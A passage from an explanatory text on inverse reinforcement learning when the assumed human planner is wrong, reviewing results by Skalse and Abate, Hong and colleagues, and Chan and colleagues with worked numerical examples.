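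Setting limits on the preferences themselves does solve it. Suppose the observer removes the shaping first, as in steps 1 and 2, and considers only rewards whose remaining size lies between two fixed positive limits. These rewards form a closed and bounded set. Under the optimal-value and soft planners, each reward gives a different policy, and the policy changes continuously with the reward. Rewards at least a given distance apart therefore can't have arbitrarily close policies, so a small enough error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the reward. This is a standard continuity argument and not part of their paper. It doesn't specify how small the policy error has to be, and it doesn't cover a wrong γ.

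Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification and that people should use it cautiously. They recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining them with other evidence. The advice is sound, but the theorems describe the worst reward an observer might encounter. To show that serious errors are common, we would need to know which rewards people actually have. Skalse and Abate add that their framework can also give guarantees that hold with high probability, if the observer can specify a set of likely rewards and considers only those.

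### A guarantee for typical data

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer infers the reward's parameters θ, such as the weight on each feature, by picking the values that make the recorded choices most probable. They measure the error in the planner by the KL divergence, the average log ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed one.

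When actions can vary continuously, the inferred parameters can be far from the true ones even if the assumed planner is arbitrarily close to the true planner. This can happen for any recorded data and any assumed planner. Suppose a driver turned the wheel by exactly 12.34 degrees. The true planner could have a spike of probability density at 12.34 that makes this turn the most likely one, but is so thin that the two planners hardly differ overall. By adding such spikes only where they favour a distant reward, an adversary can make that reward the best explanation of the data under the true planner.

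No real driver prefers 12.34 degrees to 12.33 in this way, and the adversary would have to know the data in advance. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the planners are strongly log-concave: as θ changes, the log probability of any action curves downwards by at least some amount c. They then prove that

E[ |θ̂ − θ|² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL divergence ]

The average on the left is over data the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The formula bounds the squared error, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the error by only a factor of 10.

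Suppose platform 1 is worth 1 more than platform 2 to the commuter, and her β is 0.8, but the observer assumes β = 1. She goes to platform 1 69% of the time, while the observer's planner predicts 73% for a difference of 1. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.004. With plenty of data, the observer infers a difference of 0.8, a squared error of 0.04. If the observer considers differences from −1 to 1, c is 0.14 and the formula's limit on the squared error is 0.06, quite close to the actual error.

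The limit is much looser for people who reliably choose the better action. In a choice between two actions at β = 1, c can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the better action. At p = 0.99, the multiplier 2/c is therefore more than 200.

Hong and colleagues illustrate their assumption with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They give a navigation problem where the assumption fails, but report that many natural biases satisfy it.

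The self-consistent planner violates the guarantee's concavity condition on the ledge, where the walker becomes more cautious and then bolder again as the drop gets worse. The runner is a more extreme case. Her computed policy can jump as the reward rises, and no concave function can jump like that. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an observer who assumes the self-consistent planner in these problems.

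Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is opaque and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of the difference between rewards. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of parameters fits the data best, which is usually false. This last assumption explains much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues apply their limit to people who are short-sighted or who misunderstand what their actions do, the same kinds of error that Skalse and Abate find damaging. But the damaging examples arise only when many rewards fit equally well, such as those that add 60 or 100 to both platforms, so they can't occur if the parameters allow only one reward to fit.

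### Simulated people with known biases

Theorems can show that large errors are possible or impossible, but not how often they happen. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested this by simulating people with eight kinds of error. They took the equation for Q\* and changed one part of it at a time:

| Part of the equation | Simulated errors |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
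| Transition probabilities | A wrong sense of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Weighing losses and gains differently, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| The sum over time | Attention to the most intense moment only |
| Discounting | A low γ; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

For Boltzmann noise, they replaced the maximum with the average under the Boltzmann probabilities, so their noisy person is a self-consistent planner.

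The main test used 20 random decision processes with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, for a total of 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and an observer that learns nothing scores 4.16 if all 64 reward functions are equally likely at the start.

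When the observer treated every person as a Boltzmann planner with β = 10, its inferences were very poor, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Using the wrong planner affected the inferences far more than the type of error the person had.

In one of their examples, a grid has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A short-sighted person heads for the nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see the larger one. The observer assumes the person saw both and concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more. Skalse and Abate's theorem also excludes this case, because the person's most common action isn't the best one.

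Log loss makes these results look worse than they might be in practice. Suppose an observer is almost certain of the right reward half the time, and gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 the other half. Its average log loss is 5.8, which is worse than knowing nothing, but an assistant that relied on it would often do well. Even an observer that is confidently wrong about a reward doesn't always choose badly. Shah and colleagues measured the reward that an assistant would earn and found smaller losses from assuming a Boltzmann planner, though their tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

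In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues found that an observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed number of planning steps, also did better than the Boltzmann observer. This suggests that, at least for short-sightedness, getting the general direction of a bias right matters more than getting the formula right.

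### When a bias makes rewards easier to infer

When the observer knew the person's planner exactly and had 30 actions to learn from, every type of error except the altered view of gains and losses had some setting at which the observer inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person. Strong optimism was the most informative. At the most informative setting, an optimist facing a fair coin toss between outcomes that differ in value by 1 acts as if the better outcome had a 96% chance.

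A rational person can behave the same way under many rewards, like the rational walker who kept away from the hole whatever the rewards were. Chan and colleagues prove this with a single choice between an action worth 0 and one worth 1, 2, 3 or more. A rational person always takes the better action, so the choice doesn't show how much that action is worth. A Boltzmann planner takes it with a different probability for each value, so an observer who knows the whole policy and β can work out the value exactly.

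With real data, this advantage shrinks as the values grow. At β = 1, the planner takes the better action 99.3% of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.8% of the time if it is worth 6. In 1,000 choices, we expect about seven mistakes in the first case and two or three in the second, so the observer would need a very long record to tell the values apart.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to move into a lane between two slower cars. The observer had to work out how much the driver cared about keeping up speed, with four possible weights. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged whatever the weight:

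| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred weights to the true ones | Share of the possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 0.94 | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 0.35 | 86% |

With seven steps, the observer did no better than guessing among the four rewards. The last two columns come from a different method, which estimates all of the reward's weights at once. A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are in the right proportions. A return of 100% matches the best possible drive, and 0% matches driving straight on at constant speed.

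The bottom row shows again that following a wrong reward can reduce the return only a little. The inferred weights barely resemble the true ones, but a car that followed them would still get 86% of the possible return. The same weights might do much worse on another road.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned, and the search for the weights in the last two columns started from the true weights. When the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann planner in the driving task, its inferences became much worse, as in the random problems. The variety in behaviour that provides the extra information also misleads an observer with the wrong model.

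### Testing on real people

Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in their experiments because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases or look up the person's true reward to check the inferred one. Asking people what they want doesn't reveal their true reward directly, because the experimenter then needs a model of how people report their wants.

Hong and colleagues first tested simulated biases in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. When the biased planner satisfied their assumption, a small error in the assumed planner didn't lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They then derived a bias from real people's demonstrations and reported the same result. This is some evidence that people's errors aren't like the spikes in the adversarial example, but it doesn't show that the usual planners are close enough to people for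 the guarantee to be useful.

When the true reward is unknown, experimenters can assign one, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their seven participants, or use a game whose rules set it. Such tests can reveal clumsiness, poor foresight and misunderstanding of the task. They are less likely to reveal temptation, because a task such as moving around a grid gives players no craving that conflicts with the assigned reward.
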